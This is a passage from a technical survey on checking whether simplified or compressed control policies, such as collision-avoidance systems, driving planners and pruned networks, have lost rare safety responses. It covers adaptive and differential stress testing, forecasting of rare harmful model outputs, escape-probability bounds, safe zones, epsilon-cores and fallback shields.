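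Their own method, a form of splitting, was within about 2% when it used the model's internal activity to guide the early part of each story. It generates all text with the unaltered model, but periodically copies unfinished stories that look likely to become toxic and drops some of the others, adjusting each story's statistical weight to compensate. Simplifying a policy can enlarge its set of failures much as lowering the threshold does. But a simplified model also writes different text, so engineers would have to generate new samples from it.

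Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted how large the risk would become when many more people use a model. They estimated each test prompt's probability p of producing a harmful output and converted it to the score −log(−log p). At high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts. With 900 test prompts, 86% of their forecasts for the riskiest of 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

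Across all the test sizes tried, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The forecasting method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the later ones, and that risk keeps rising smoothly beyond the ten riskiest prompts. A compressed model that has lost its response to one unusual kind of request could violate the second assumption, because its risk would jump on prompts that a sample of 900 might not include.

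## Searching for lost behaviour with adaptive stress testing

A failure rate shows how often a simplified policy fails, but not what goes wrong. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely run that ends in failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this task from finding any failure and from estimating the probability of failure.

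Likelihood matters because an unrestricted search can nearly always cause a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment, causing a collision that nobody could avoid. A collision that needs only slightly unusual traffic is more worrying, and an engineer can learn more about the policy from it.

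### A reward for likely failures

The simulator contains the policy under test and its environment. Lee and colleagues use the word "disturbances" for everything random in that environment, such as gusts of wind or the movements of pedestrians. A probability model p(x | s) gives the chance of disturbance x in state s. Ordinary simulation draws the disturbances at random, but in a stress test a second program, the searching agent, chooses them:

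1. The searching agent chooses a disturbance.
2. The policy responds, and the simulator moves forward one step.
3. The searching agent receives a reward.
4. When the run ends, the searching agent adjusts its choices and starts another run.

The policy stays fixed throughout, and only the searching agent learns. Its reward has three parts:

- a bonus R_E if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from failure
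- log p(x | s) for each disturbance along the way

The second part guides the search before it has found any failure, since a miss by 2 metres scores better than a miss by 20. The third part makes the search prefer likely sequences, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities:

log p(x₀) + log p(x₁) + … = log [p(x₀) × p(x₁) × …]

Suppose a simplified policy no longer brakes for pedestrians, and the bonus is 100. The table scores three invented sequences of disturbances.

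| What the pedestrian does | Probability of each step | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps out, keeps walking, keeps walking | 0.001, 0.9, 0.9 | Collision | 100 − 7.1 = 92.9 |
| Waits, steps out, suddenly runs | 0.999, 0.001, 0.01 | Collision | 100 − 11.5 = 88.5 |
| Waits the whole time | 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 | Car passes 3 metres away | −3 − 0.003 ≈ −3.0 |

The first collision is about 81 times as likely as the second and scores 4.4 points more. Without the bonus, the uneventful run would score highest, so the bonus has to be larger than the penalty for unlikely disturbances.

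The logarithm also keeps very rare hazards worth finding. A hazard that occurs once in 100,000 trips lowers the searching agent's reward by 11.5 points, and one that occurs once in ten million lowers it by 16.1. In an average return, the second hazard would count only a hundredth as much as the first.

The reward does not depend on how severe a failure is. The most likely single run may also not show the most common kind of failure, because many less likely runs of another kind can have a higher total probability.

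### Stress tests of ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system. They received the system as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the searching agent couldn't see the full state or set it directly. The agent chose random seeds instead. A seed is a number that determines the simulator's random draws, so repeating a sequence of seeds reproduces the same run.

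The search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, keeps a tree of the seed sequences it has tried. It mostly extends the sequences that have scored best, but gives some preference to those it has tried less often. It finishes each new run with random seeds and stores the best run so far, which engineers can replay.

Choosing seeds limits what the search can find, because new seeds produce disturbances at their natural rates. If a failure requires five disturbances in a row, each with a one in ten chance, random testing would produce it about once in 100,000 runs. A search that builds on its best runs might need only about 50 tries, ten for each disturbance, if each one brings the run measurably closer to failure. But if the failure requires a single disturbance with a one in 100,000 chance, the search would need about as many seeds as random testing. To test the response to a pedestrian on the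 motorway, an engineer should therefore start each run with a pedestrian near the road, or let the searching agent choose disturbances directly.

Lee and colleagues similarly started their aircraft in positions likely to lead to a near-collision (coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). For encounters between two aircraft, a statistical model based on radar data supplied the starting positions. The searching agent controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an advisory. The pilots obeyed every advisory exactly, starting five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

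The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. In several cases, two aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot responded to an advisory, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In some of the three-aircraft encounters, all three received instructions to climb or descend at the same rate, which did nothing to separate them. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and messages between pairs can conflict when three aircraft meet, a problem the developers already knew about.

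Random simulation found no near-collisions in the same computing time, while the tree search found more the longer it ran. But the 18 in 100 is not a failure rate, because the search steered the pilots towards near-collisions, and many of the resulting manoeuvres would be extremely unusual in practice. When a later version of ACAS X was tested on almost 6 million random encounters from the same statistical model, about one in 5,700 led to a near-collision.

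### Running two systems side by side

An ordinary stress test of a simplified policy may find failures that the original policy shares. Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version, which searches for the most likely run in which one system fails and another doesn't. They proposed using it to check whether a new version of a system has introduced problems.

The method runs two copies of the simulator, identical except for the system inside. To look for behaviour lost in simplification, an engineer would put the simplified policy in the first and the original in the second. The searching agent sends the same seeds to both and receives one combined reward:

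- +R_E if the simplified policy fails, or −d₁ if it doesn't
- −R_E if the original fails, or +d₂ if it doesn't
- log p₁ + log p₂ at each step, for the disturbances in the two simulators

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances from failure. The outcome scores below use a bonus of 100 and invented distances, and do not yet include the log-probabilities.

| | Original stops 5 metres short | Original hits the pedestrian |
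|---|---|---|
| Simplified policy hits the pedestrian | 100 + 5 = 105 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| Simplified policy stops 2 metres short | −2 + 5 = 3 | −2 − 100 = −102 |

If a pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop, both policies crash and the bonuses cancel, so unavoidable accidents don't raise the search's score. Differences in actions that leave both cars safe raise it only a little. The score is highest in the relevant case, where the original policy brakes in time and the simplified one doesn't.

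An engineer could instead stress-test the simplified policy alone and replay each failure with the original. Lee and colleagues point out that such a search chooses disturbances without using the original policy. It could spend all its time on accidents that neither policy can avoid.

They ran the differential search on ACAS X and TCAS, the system it replaces, from 2,700 starting positions, keeping the ten best runs from each. In the search for ACAS X failures, 28 of the 27,000 runs, from 10 starting positions, contained a near-collision that TCAS avoided. The reverse search found 39 runs, from 22 starting positions, in which TCAS had a near-collision that ACAS X avoided. This agrees with random simulations in which ACAS X had between 17% and 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS. But the counts are weak evidence by themselves, since runs from the same starting position are often similar and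 the search isn't designed to measure rates.

ACAS X alerts pilots later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one encounter found by the differential search, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both aircraft early enough to keep them apart, but ACAS X warned them too late. Although ACAS X is safer on average, it had lost a response that its predecessor had.

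A difference between two runs can also be due to luck, because the same seeds produce the same disturbances only while the two systems behave alike. The reward somewhat favours these lucky differences, because it penalises an unlikely disturbance twice, once in each simulator, if it occurs before the runs diverge, but only once if it occurs afterwards in just one simulator. An engineer should therefore rerun both policies many times from the moment they first differ, with random disturbances, and check that the simplified policy crashes more often.

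### Has anyone tried this on a simplified policy?

No published study appears to have run a differential stress test on a policy and its simplified version. In the closest comparison of policies, reported in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) reduced a robot-arm policy from 12 layers to 8 and ran both versions from the same starting positions. The task was to put an aubergine in a basket. The original succeeded in 40 of 72 runs and the smaller policy in none, although the smaller policy had matched the original almost exactly on recorded data. In a closely monitored set of 24 runs, the smaller policy moved the aubergine 18 times and grasped it 11 times, but never got it to the basket.

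Jia didn't need a search to find a failure that happened every time. Irfan and colleagues likewise relied on fixed driving tests.

Researchers have searched directly for what compression changes in image classifiers. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) presents DFLARE, which searches for images on which a compressed network and its original give different answers. *DiverGet*, by Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2022), searches for natural-looking distortions that expose such differences in quantized networks, and succeeded on average four times as often as an earlier method. Because a classifier's outputs don't affect its later inputs, these tools don't have to follow a mistake through time.

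The technical obstacles to a differential test of a simplified policy seem small, because an engineer who has just simplified a policy normally still has the original and a simulator that can run both. The engineer may also be able to reuse some of the searching agent's training. Sitorus and colleagues trained a searching agent to steer other ships into the path of a vessel with a collision avoidance system, and report that the agent could remain effective after they replaced that system with another version. But an agent that has learned the original policy's weaknesses may keep returning to them, so the engineer should also train a new one from scratch.

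### A commercial truck

Until recently, researchers had tested these methods on driving systems much simpler than commercial ones. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a motorway. The disturbances are errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Along the road, these errors are typically 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the vehicle.

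The researchers ran 2,000 random simulations, which took 26 hours and produced no collisions. By the 3/n rule, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. A standard simple driver model crashed in 40% of random runs, so failures are much harder to find in the commercial system. After 1,000 training runs, the searching agent caused a collision in about 95% of its next 300 runs. It caused one every time when the researchers moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or further away.

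They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, or DiFS. It starts with 500 ordinary sequences of position errors and keeps the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle. It then trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, to produce similar sequences, and repeats the process. Only 9 of its 300 test runs ended in a collision, and finding each collision cost about 52 cents of computing time, compared with 2 cents for the stress test.

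But the DiFS collisions were much more likely. The logarithm of a sequence's probability density averaged about −1,490 for DiFS and −2,870 for the stress test. The stress test was meant to find the most likely failures but settled on comparatively unlikely ones. In most of them, the searching agent first shifted the other vehicle's apparent position to the right for no benefit, although the errors had to shift it to the left to cause a crash.

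Warner and colleagues then checked whether the truck could have avoided the nine DiFS collisions. In four, it would have had to brake harder than it physically could, so they attributed only five to the planner. A differential search could filter out some unavoidable failures automatically, since they would affect both versions.

### Using one system to predict another

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, pair systems for a different purpose. They want to find failures in a target system that is expensive to test, such as a real robot, with the help of a cheap proxy, such as a simulation. Their method trains a model to predict how badly the target will do in each scenario, then corrects the prediction using the proxy:

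corrected score = average of (predicted target score − β × proxy score) + β × average proxy score

The first average covers scenarios scored on both systems, and the second covers additional scenarios tested only on the proxy. The factor β is larger when the two systems' scores rise and fall together, and close to zero when the proxy's scores are little help in predicting the target's. The method then picks scenarios that have a high corrected score and differ from those already tested.

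In driving, robot-arm and walking-robot tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and earlier search methods, though the gain was often smaller. On a real four-legged robot, with a budget of 30 tests, about 60% of its tests revealed a failure, compared with 50% for a rival method. The difference was clearer for the most severe failures, which occurred in about 20% of its tests and none of the rival's.

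An engineer could use the original policy as the proxy for its simplified version, but it would be least helpful for finding responses that simplification has removed, because the original does well in exactly the scenarios where the simplified policy fails. Parashar and colleagues did find cases in which the proxy succeeded and the target failed, but the method has to learn about such cases from tests of the target. It might be better to use the simplified policy in a simulator as the proxy and the same policy in a real vehicle as the target.

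### Searching where the recordings are thin

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, search for many different failures in a single policy. They first group the states from recorded runs into a small map of the policy's behaviour, and a verification program checks the map for routes to danger. They then start new runs from the riskiest recorded states. When a run reaches a state that resembles the recordings, they alter it to move towards less familiar states. This focus on unfamiliar states makes the method well suited to testing frequency-based simplification.

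They tested it on two navigation tasks and a simulated insulin-dosing task. The verification program found between 5 and 11 violations per task. The search found 94 and 86 in the navigation tasks, more than either of two other methods, though the violations found by one of them, DRLFuzz, were more varied. In the dosing task, DRLFuzz found more violations than the search, but they were less varied and closer to the recorded data.

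These counts need some caution because the search records a violation when a trained network estimates that the risk is above a threshold, whether or not an accident follows. Altering states directly can also produce situations that no real run would reach. Adaptive stress testing avoids this second problem by running the simulator from the start to reach every state.

### What the search can miss

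Every result depends on the simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes tests of a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators. The same scenarios led to notably different safety violations, partly because the cars and pedestrians moved differently in each. The paper recommends using more than one simulator.

The disturbance model matters as much, because a search can't find a lost response to pedestrians if the model contains no pedestrians. Giving them the wrong probability does less harm. If the engineer makes pedestrians ten times too rare, each appearance lowers the score by an extra 2.3 points, which may change which failure ranks first but won't make a collision score below an uneventful run. Warner and colleagues treated their model as the largest error that a sensor meeting its specification could make, and didn't measure the truck's real sensor errors.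 They also didn't study how well the simulated collisions would carry over to a real truck.

A search can also keep finding the same failure, because once a searching agent has found a likely crash, it earns more reward by refining that crash than by looking elsewhere. For a simplified policy, an obvious lost response could hide a second one. One remedy is to add a reward for failures that differ from earlier ones, but the search can then find fewer failures. When Parashar and colleagues removed their preference for unfamiliar scenarios in a test of a car's vision system, the share of tests that found a failure rose from 24% to about 30%, while their measure of how widely the failures were spread fell from 0.78 to 0.60 or lower.

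Diffusion models offer another remedy, since they learn to reproduce the whole range of failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduced DiFS, whose samples matched the true distribution of failures better than those of rival methods on five test problems. In one traffic scenario from *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the cross-entropy method produced too few failures of two common kinds and too many of a rare one, while the diffusion model captured the range better. However, DiFS starts from ordinary random samples, so it may miss a kind of failure that none of them comes near.

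The policy may still be unsafe even if the search finds nothing. For the 82 two-aircraft starting positions where the search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Katz and colleagues say that stress testing in general provides no guarantees because it doesn't cover every scenario.

Even a formal check can miss violations if it examines only a summary of the policy. Le and colleagues added a safety shield that switches their navigation policies to a more cautious one when the estimated risk is high. The verification program then found no violations, but the search still found 63 in one task and 57 in the other. Le and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that their full method misses a violation, but the proof assumes that their networks estimate risk accurately everywhere and reliably recognize unfamiliar states.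 Those assumptions are hardest to check for rare dangers.

An engineer can at least test the search by deleting a known response from the policy, such as braking for pedestrians, and checking whether the search finds the resulting crash. Finding it gives the engineer some reason to trust the search for similar dangers, but if the search misses the crash, its failure to find other problems is little evidence that there are none. Ruling out failures altogether requires a model of the environment. Pranger and colleagues use one to calculate a pessimistic estimate of safety. The estimate assumes the worst about every decision they haven't yet tested, so any state that is safe under it is provably safe in the model.

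## What can be guaranteed about a simplified policy

A search can miss a lost response, so an engineer who wants to bound the damage needs a guarantee that holds on every run, including those nobody has simulated. The most useful guarantee is that the simplified policy does exactly what the original does on a known set of states.

### The escape bound

If two policies act identically in every state of a set K, using the same probabilities when they choose at random, we can compare them by running both with the same random events. Both runs pass through the same states until they leave K, which they do at the same moment. If they never leave, they do the same harm.

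Only runs that leave K can therefore differ. If the harm done on a run lies between 0 and C, then

added expected harm ≤ P(a run leaves K) × C

The probability on the right is the escape probability. The earlier hazard occurs once in 10,000 runs, and a crash there loses 10,000. If K contains everything except that hazard, the bound is 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1. A policy that crashes at every hazard loses 1 on average, so nobody can prove a smaller bound without examining the fallback behaviour.

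An engineer can estimate the escape probability before building the simplified policy by running the original. Both policies act identically until the moment of escape, so they have the same escape probability, even though the original's visit counts are usually a poor guide to where a copy will go. If 30,000 runs of the original all stay inside K, the probability is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. These have to be fresh runs, because if K was built from recorded runs, it contains those runs by construction.

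The bound is pessimistic when most of the dropped states are harmless. If one trip in 100 leaves K at an unfamiliar toll booth, the bound in the example rises from 1 to about 100, even though the toll booth is harmless. A finer version multiplies the probability of each exit by the worst harm that can follow from it, but this requires the engineer to know which exits are dangerous.

Adding states to K never raises the bound, but it may temporarily make the policy worse. Pouget and colleagues found that restoring more of the original decisions did not always improve the reward.

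### When the copy is only approximate

Most student networks copy their teacher closely without matching it exactly on any set that an engineer can name. The two runs can then separate while still inside K. If the policies choose different actions with probability at most ε at each step, the chance that they have separated within H steps is at most Hε, and the bound becomes

added expected harm ≤ [P(a run leaves K) + Hε] × C

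With runs of 1,000 steps, a student that matches 99.99% of its teacher's choices has Hε = 0.1. In the example, the bound rises from 1 to about 1,000. Almost all of the increase comes from small disagreements in familiar states. Most of these probably do no harm, but the formula doesn't distinguish them from harmful ones.

For discounted returns, Mazoure and colleagues use an older result about predicting the new policy's return from the original's visit frequencies. The error of that prediction is at most

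4α²γA / (1 − γ)²

where A is the largest advantage of any action, in absolute size, and α is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. With γ = 0.99, A = 1 and α = 0.01, the limit is about 4. But α is a maximum over all states, however rare. A single dropped response can make it 1, and the limit is then about 39,600. This bound suits a policy that is slightly wrong everywhere, and the escape bound suits one that is exactly right in most places and possibly disastrous in the rest.

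Exact agreement is expensive for a network. The hybrid collision avoidance system described earlier achieves it only by keeping part of the original table.

### Safe zones

An engineer choosing K can draw on *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz, 2022), which takes a fixed policy and run length and looks for a small set of states that runs seldom leave, called a safe zone. These states are "safe" only in the sense that they are familiar, so a safe zone can include harmful states. If a car hits the same wall on every trip, for example, its safe zone includes the collision.

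Keeping only the most visited states can fail badly, because a run leaves the kept set if even one of its states is missing. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cut-down edition of Microsoft Office. If the designers kept only the 90% most popular states, they might leave out the one for saving a document, because saving takes up little of a session even though most sessions include it.

Ranking states by the share of runs that reach them doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose 60% of trips follow the same five road sections and then split onto 60 different streets, while the other 40% follow a different five sections from start to finish. If only five sections can be kept, the five most visited contain no complete trip, while the other five contain 40% of all trips. Cohen and colleagues saw the same effect on a grid of 900 positions, where a simple greedy method limited to 60 states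 chose a disconnected set that contained no complete run.

The value of including a state thus depends on which others are in the set, which makes the smallest safe zone hard to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even if the engineer knows every transition probability and runs last only two steps. No known algorithm solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. The proof can be pictured using a network of people who each have d friends. A walk starts with one person, moves to a random friend, then to a random friend of that friend. A group of k people contains the whole walk with probability at most ((k − 1)/d)², reaching that figure only if all k are friends with one another. A quick method for finding the best safe zone would therefore also find groups of mutual friends, a well-known hard problem.

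The practical algorithm samples runs and adds all the states of each accepted run to the set. If a run would add m new states, the algorithm accepts it with probability 1/m, so the set tends to grow a little at a time. The final set is roughly twice the smallest possible size, and its escape probability is roughly twice what the engineer asked for.

A factor of two matters less than the number of runs needed to measure small probabilities. The formula that Cohen and colleagues use requires about 265 million runs to estimate an escape probability to within 0.0001 with 99% confidence, and the algorithm repeats the estimate each time it enlarges the set. In their own, much less demanding demonstration on the grid, 250 states contained more than 80% of runs, which is good for a summary of the policy but leaves far too many escapes for a safety argument.

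### Epsilon-cores and the flight example

A safe zone is defined for a single policy. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019), in *Of Cores*, define a stronger kind of set, the ε-core, which every policy has a probability of less than ε of leaving. They prove that ignoring everything outside an ε-core changes the calculated maximum probability of reaching any target by less than ε. This guarantee fails for at least one target if the set is not an ε-core.

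If the set is a core, the escape probability stays below ε even when the simplified policy makes mistakes inside it. But a core has to be large, because it can leave out only states that stay rare however the car drives, such as the pedestrian on the motorway. It has to include the hard shoulder, however well the original policy holds its lane, because another policy could drive there.

Finding a core of a given size is also computationally hard, so Křetínský and Meggendorfer use simulations to grow one. Their algorithm tracks an upper bound on the probability of reaching unexplored states and stops when the bound for the starting state falls below ε. The bound holds even though simulations guided the search, as long as the model's transition probabilities are correct.

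In the paper's example of a simplified flight, cosmic radiation causes a hazardous bit flip in the flight computer with probability 10⁻¹⁰, and the aircraft then goes through a complicated recovery procedure with many states. An analyst who wants the probability of a safe arrival can skip the procedure and assume that every bit flip ends in a crash, which makes the answer too low by at most 10⁻¹⁰. With ε set to 10⁻⁶, a minimal core leaves out the bit flip and the whole procedure.

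This is sound as analysis because the real aircraft still has its recovery procedure. But an engineer might use the same core to simplify the controller, and delete the procedure because its states lie outside the core. The next bit flip may then cause the crash that the analyst had only assumed. The error limit still holds, but it now limits the number of additional crashes instead of the error in a calculation.

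Suppose airlines make 40 million flights a year. Deleting this one procedure would add at most 40,000,000 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.004 crashes a year, or one every 250 years. Some engineers might accept that, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would also allow the responses to 9,000 separate hazards to be deleted, each as rare as the bit flip, which could cause 36 crashes a year. Keeping the added crashes to at most one a century would require a tolerance ε of no more than 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

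Which sets of states count as cores depends on the length of a run as well as on ε. If a system runs forever and can always get from any state to any other, its only core is the entire set of states, because it eventually reaches even the rarest state. Křetínský and Meggendorfer therefore also define cores for a fixed number of steps.

Theorists also use policies that take a default action wherever a state is too hard to reach. *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (2023) analyses these "truncated" policies and bounds the reward they lose. This works well in a proof, where nobody has to deploy the truncated policy.

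### A theorem about pruning unvisited states

Mazoure and colleagues support their pruning rule, which chooses at random in states that the recorded runs never visited, with a theorem. Let N be the number of recorded runs, |S||A| the number of state-action pairs and R the largest reward. With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ,

|J(π) − J(π_pruned)| ≤ [2R / (1 − γ)] × √[(3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ)) / (2N)]

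where J is the average return. Take 10,000 state-action pairs, a million runs, γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.01. The square root is about 0.1225 and the factor in front is 200, so the bound is about 24.5, with 98% probability. The return itself can be at most 100. The theorem would therefore allow pruning to cost a quarter of the best possible score.

The bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to 1 would take about 600 million runs. It also grows in proportion to the largest reward or penalty. If the penalty for a crash is 10,000, R is at least 10,000 and the bound is at least 245,000, even though the policy earns at most 100.

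The escape bound can be far tighter than the theorem with similar data. Suppose the original policy never acts at random, so the pruned table copies it exactly in every row the recorded runs visited. If the engineer makes another million runs and none reaches a deleted row, the escape probability is below 3 in a million with 95% confidence. If a crash ends the run, pruning can then lower the average return by at most about 0.03. The theorem is much looser because it must hold for every policy and environment of that size, without a fresh test.

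The theorem comes from Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*. They assume a finite number of states and actions, independent runs and bounded rewards. One step of their proof compares the reconstructed policy's visits with the recorded ones. For this step they reuse a limit derived for independent data, arguing that the visits should be closer than usual because the policy was built from that same recording. This is plausible, but they do not prove it. The theorem also covers only states with no recorded visits, so it doesn't justify a higher cut-off.

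Mazoure and colleagues give a second theorem, which bounds how far pruning can shift the long-run share of visits to each state. The theorem assumes that the system can always get from any state to any other, which is false if a crash can end the operation for good.

### Fixing the safe actions first

In all these bounds, losses in safety and performance count against the same small tolerance. *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) treats the two separately. Its main example is a cruise control that must keep a minimum distance from the car in front, whatever that car does within its physical limits, and subject to that should follow as closely as possible.

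A program first works out which actions keep the car safe for every combination of speeds and distance. It ignores probabilities, so the actions must be safe even if the car in front stops suddenly, however rarely that happens. A learning algorithm then picks the best safe action in each situation. The resulting list has almost 6 million entries, and a decision tree with 2,713 nodes reproduces every relevant decision in it.

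To get a smaller tree, Ashok and colleagues simplify the sets of safe actions before the learning step. When they merge two leaves, the new leaf keeps only the actions that are safe in every situation it covers. If one leaf allows only slowing down and the other allows slowing down or holding speed, the merged leaf allows only slowing down. They don't merge leaves that have no safe action in common.

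Ordinary tree-building would choose a leaf's action by majority. Ashok and colleagues' rule removes "hold speed" from the whole leaf if just one situation in it has a pedestrian, regardless of visit counts.

The downside of simplification is then worse performance. The table shows some of their trees for the cruise control, all of which are safe, with the total distance to the car in front over a run (lower is better).

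| Simplification | Nodes | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| One round of merging | 1,725 | 3,618 |
| Two rounds of merging | 1,267 | 4,240 |
| Two rounds, with fewer splits | 1,131 | 14,039 |
| Two rounds, with the fewest splits tested | 877 | 14,292 |

Slightly different settings gave a tree of 1,247 nodes that followed the other car about 60% less closely than the full version. Shrinking the tree further made performance collapse, and the car stayed so far behind that an engineer would notice in any ordinary test. Ashok and colleagues also built a tree with only 25 nodes by basing its decision rules on the physics of braking, such as how long the car in front would take to reach its lowest speed.

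The method needs a model of the environment and a strategy that is provably safe in it, and the proof covers only what the model contains. For many tasks, no provably safe strategy exists. If a pedestrian can step out a metre in front of a moving car, for example, no action is safe, so the engineer has to exclude that case or accept a probabilistic guarantee. The program must also work through a grid of all situations, which is feasible for two cars on one road but not for raw camera images.

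### Calculating the effect of pruning exactly

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measure how pruning a network affects its safety. Their method, VERINTER, starts from a complete model of the environment. It runs the network on every state the policy can reach and combines the resulting actions with the model to build a large table of transition probabilities. A model checker then calculates the exact probability of a chosen event, such as a collision, rather than estimating it from samples. Gross and Spieker repeat the calculation after pruning the network and compare the two probabilities.

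In one environment, the original policy avoided collisions with a probability of 0.68. Cutting all the connections from one input lowered that probability to 0.25. In four other environments, removing an input changed the measured probability by at most 0.01. Pruning small weights in the first layer made a simulated taxi slightly more likely to finish two jobs, so pruning can improve or worsen performance.

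An exact calculation detects rare failures as well as common ones. If pruning adds one crash per ten billion runs, the result will show it, provided the engineer calculates enough decimal places. The engineer still has to choose a limit, and under Gross and Spieker's example, which flags a collision probability above 1%, a policy that had lost its response to a rare danger would usually still pass. It is better to start the calculation from the point where the hazard has occurred and find how likely the policy is to crash from there.

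The method works only for policies without memory, and only when the model checker can handle the number of states and transitions. Its results also depend on the transition probabilities. An error in how often pedestrians appear would change the overall crash probability, but it would have much less effect on the crash probability calculated from a state where a pedestrian is already present.

### Repairing a policy that fails its proof

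A failed proof shows that a tree may be unsafe, but not how to fix it. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses failed proofs to guide further training. Its program starts with all possible starting states and calculates, step by step, every state the policy could reach. It slightly overestimates the set of reachable states, so a proof of safety is reliable but a reported failure may be a false alarm. If any of these states break the safety rule, the program traces them back to earlier states and training resumes from those. The program then checks the new tree in the same way.

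Half of the new training runs begin in these problem regions, split equally among the regions regardless of size. Frequency weighting would give the smallest regions almost none of these runs.

On a task where a car must build up enough speed to climb out of a valley, none of the 12 starting policies passed. After at most five rounds of training and checking, 53 of 60 attempts ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. Without the problem regions, 46 attempts succeeded, so further training and repeated checking accounted for much of the benefit.

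On the pole-balancing task, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps, mostly because the program ran out of memory. The repairs also lowered the average return from 496 to 423 out of 500.

König and colleagues also checked six tree policies with nearly perfect scores on the pole task, three of them built with VIPER. All six passed when the check covered the first ten steps, as in Bastani and colleagues' proof, but none passed when it covered 200. One VIPER tree failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, so 1,000 test runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failure. The problem was not visible in the average reward, even though the reward in this task completely covers the safety rule.

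The proofs require known equations of motion, which here include no randomness, and they cover a fixed number of steps. The computation required grows quickly with the number of measurements and the size of the tree. These tasks have two and four measurements, while the small driving policy of Irfan and colleagues has 29 inputs.

### Handing control back

An engineer who can't prove that the simplified policy is safe everywhere can restrict where it acts. The simplified policy runs while the system is inside K, and something else takes over when the system leaves. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a robotic arm on an assembly line could alert a human operator when a run leaves its safe zone. The original policy could also take over.

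If the simplified policy matches the original exactly inside K and the original takes over at every exit, the combined system behaves like the original and adds no harm. The original takes over in a state it would have reached by itself. With an approximate copy, the car may already be half off the road when the original takes over.

The system also has to notice that it has left K. If it misses a share m of the exits, the bound becomes

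added expected harm ≤ m × P(a run leaves K) × C

In the running example, a detector that misses one exit in 100 lowers the bound from 1 to 0.01. With camera images, however, the misses won't be random, because the detector is most likely to miss a danger that looks like a familiar scene.

Keeping the original policy gives up the memory savings but can still save time and energy, since the smaller policy handles nearly every step. This works poorly if the original was too slow for the vehicle's computer, because slow answers do the most damage in an emergency.

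A safety filter, or shield, is often a better replacement. It checks each proposed action and overrides those that could lead to danger. König and colleagues point out that the filter, rather than the policy, must then be provably safe, and that it must stay in place for as long as the policy is in use. A filter can be much simpler than the policy because it only has to identify unacceptable actions, but it still needs a model of the dangers it guards against.

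Simão and colleagues apply the same principle when they train a new policy from recordings of an old one. In their approach, known as SPIBB, the new policy may change the probability of an action only if the recording contains that action in that state at least a set number of times. Otherwise it keeps the old probability. The theorem that Mazoure and colleagues use to justify random choice in unvisited states thus comes from work on a method that relies on the old policy in rare ones. (Simão and colleagues also fall back on random choice in unvisited states, but only because they consider cases in which the old policy is unavailable.)

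### Changing behaviour only where data are dense

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) takes this further with a method called Decision Points RL. The method recommends an action in a state only if the recording contains at least n uses of that action there and their average outcome was at least as good as usual. Everywhere else, it defers to whoever made the decisions before, so rare states keep their original responses.

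The method was tested on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, where the existing policy was the doctors'. With n set to 50, it deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, so it recommended few changes, which a doctor can review much more easily than an entirely new policy. It was the only method tested that had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions, though this estimate came from past records and not from treating patients.

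Sharma and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the average return falls by no more than

[V_max / (1 − γ)] × √[log(M/δ) / n]

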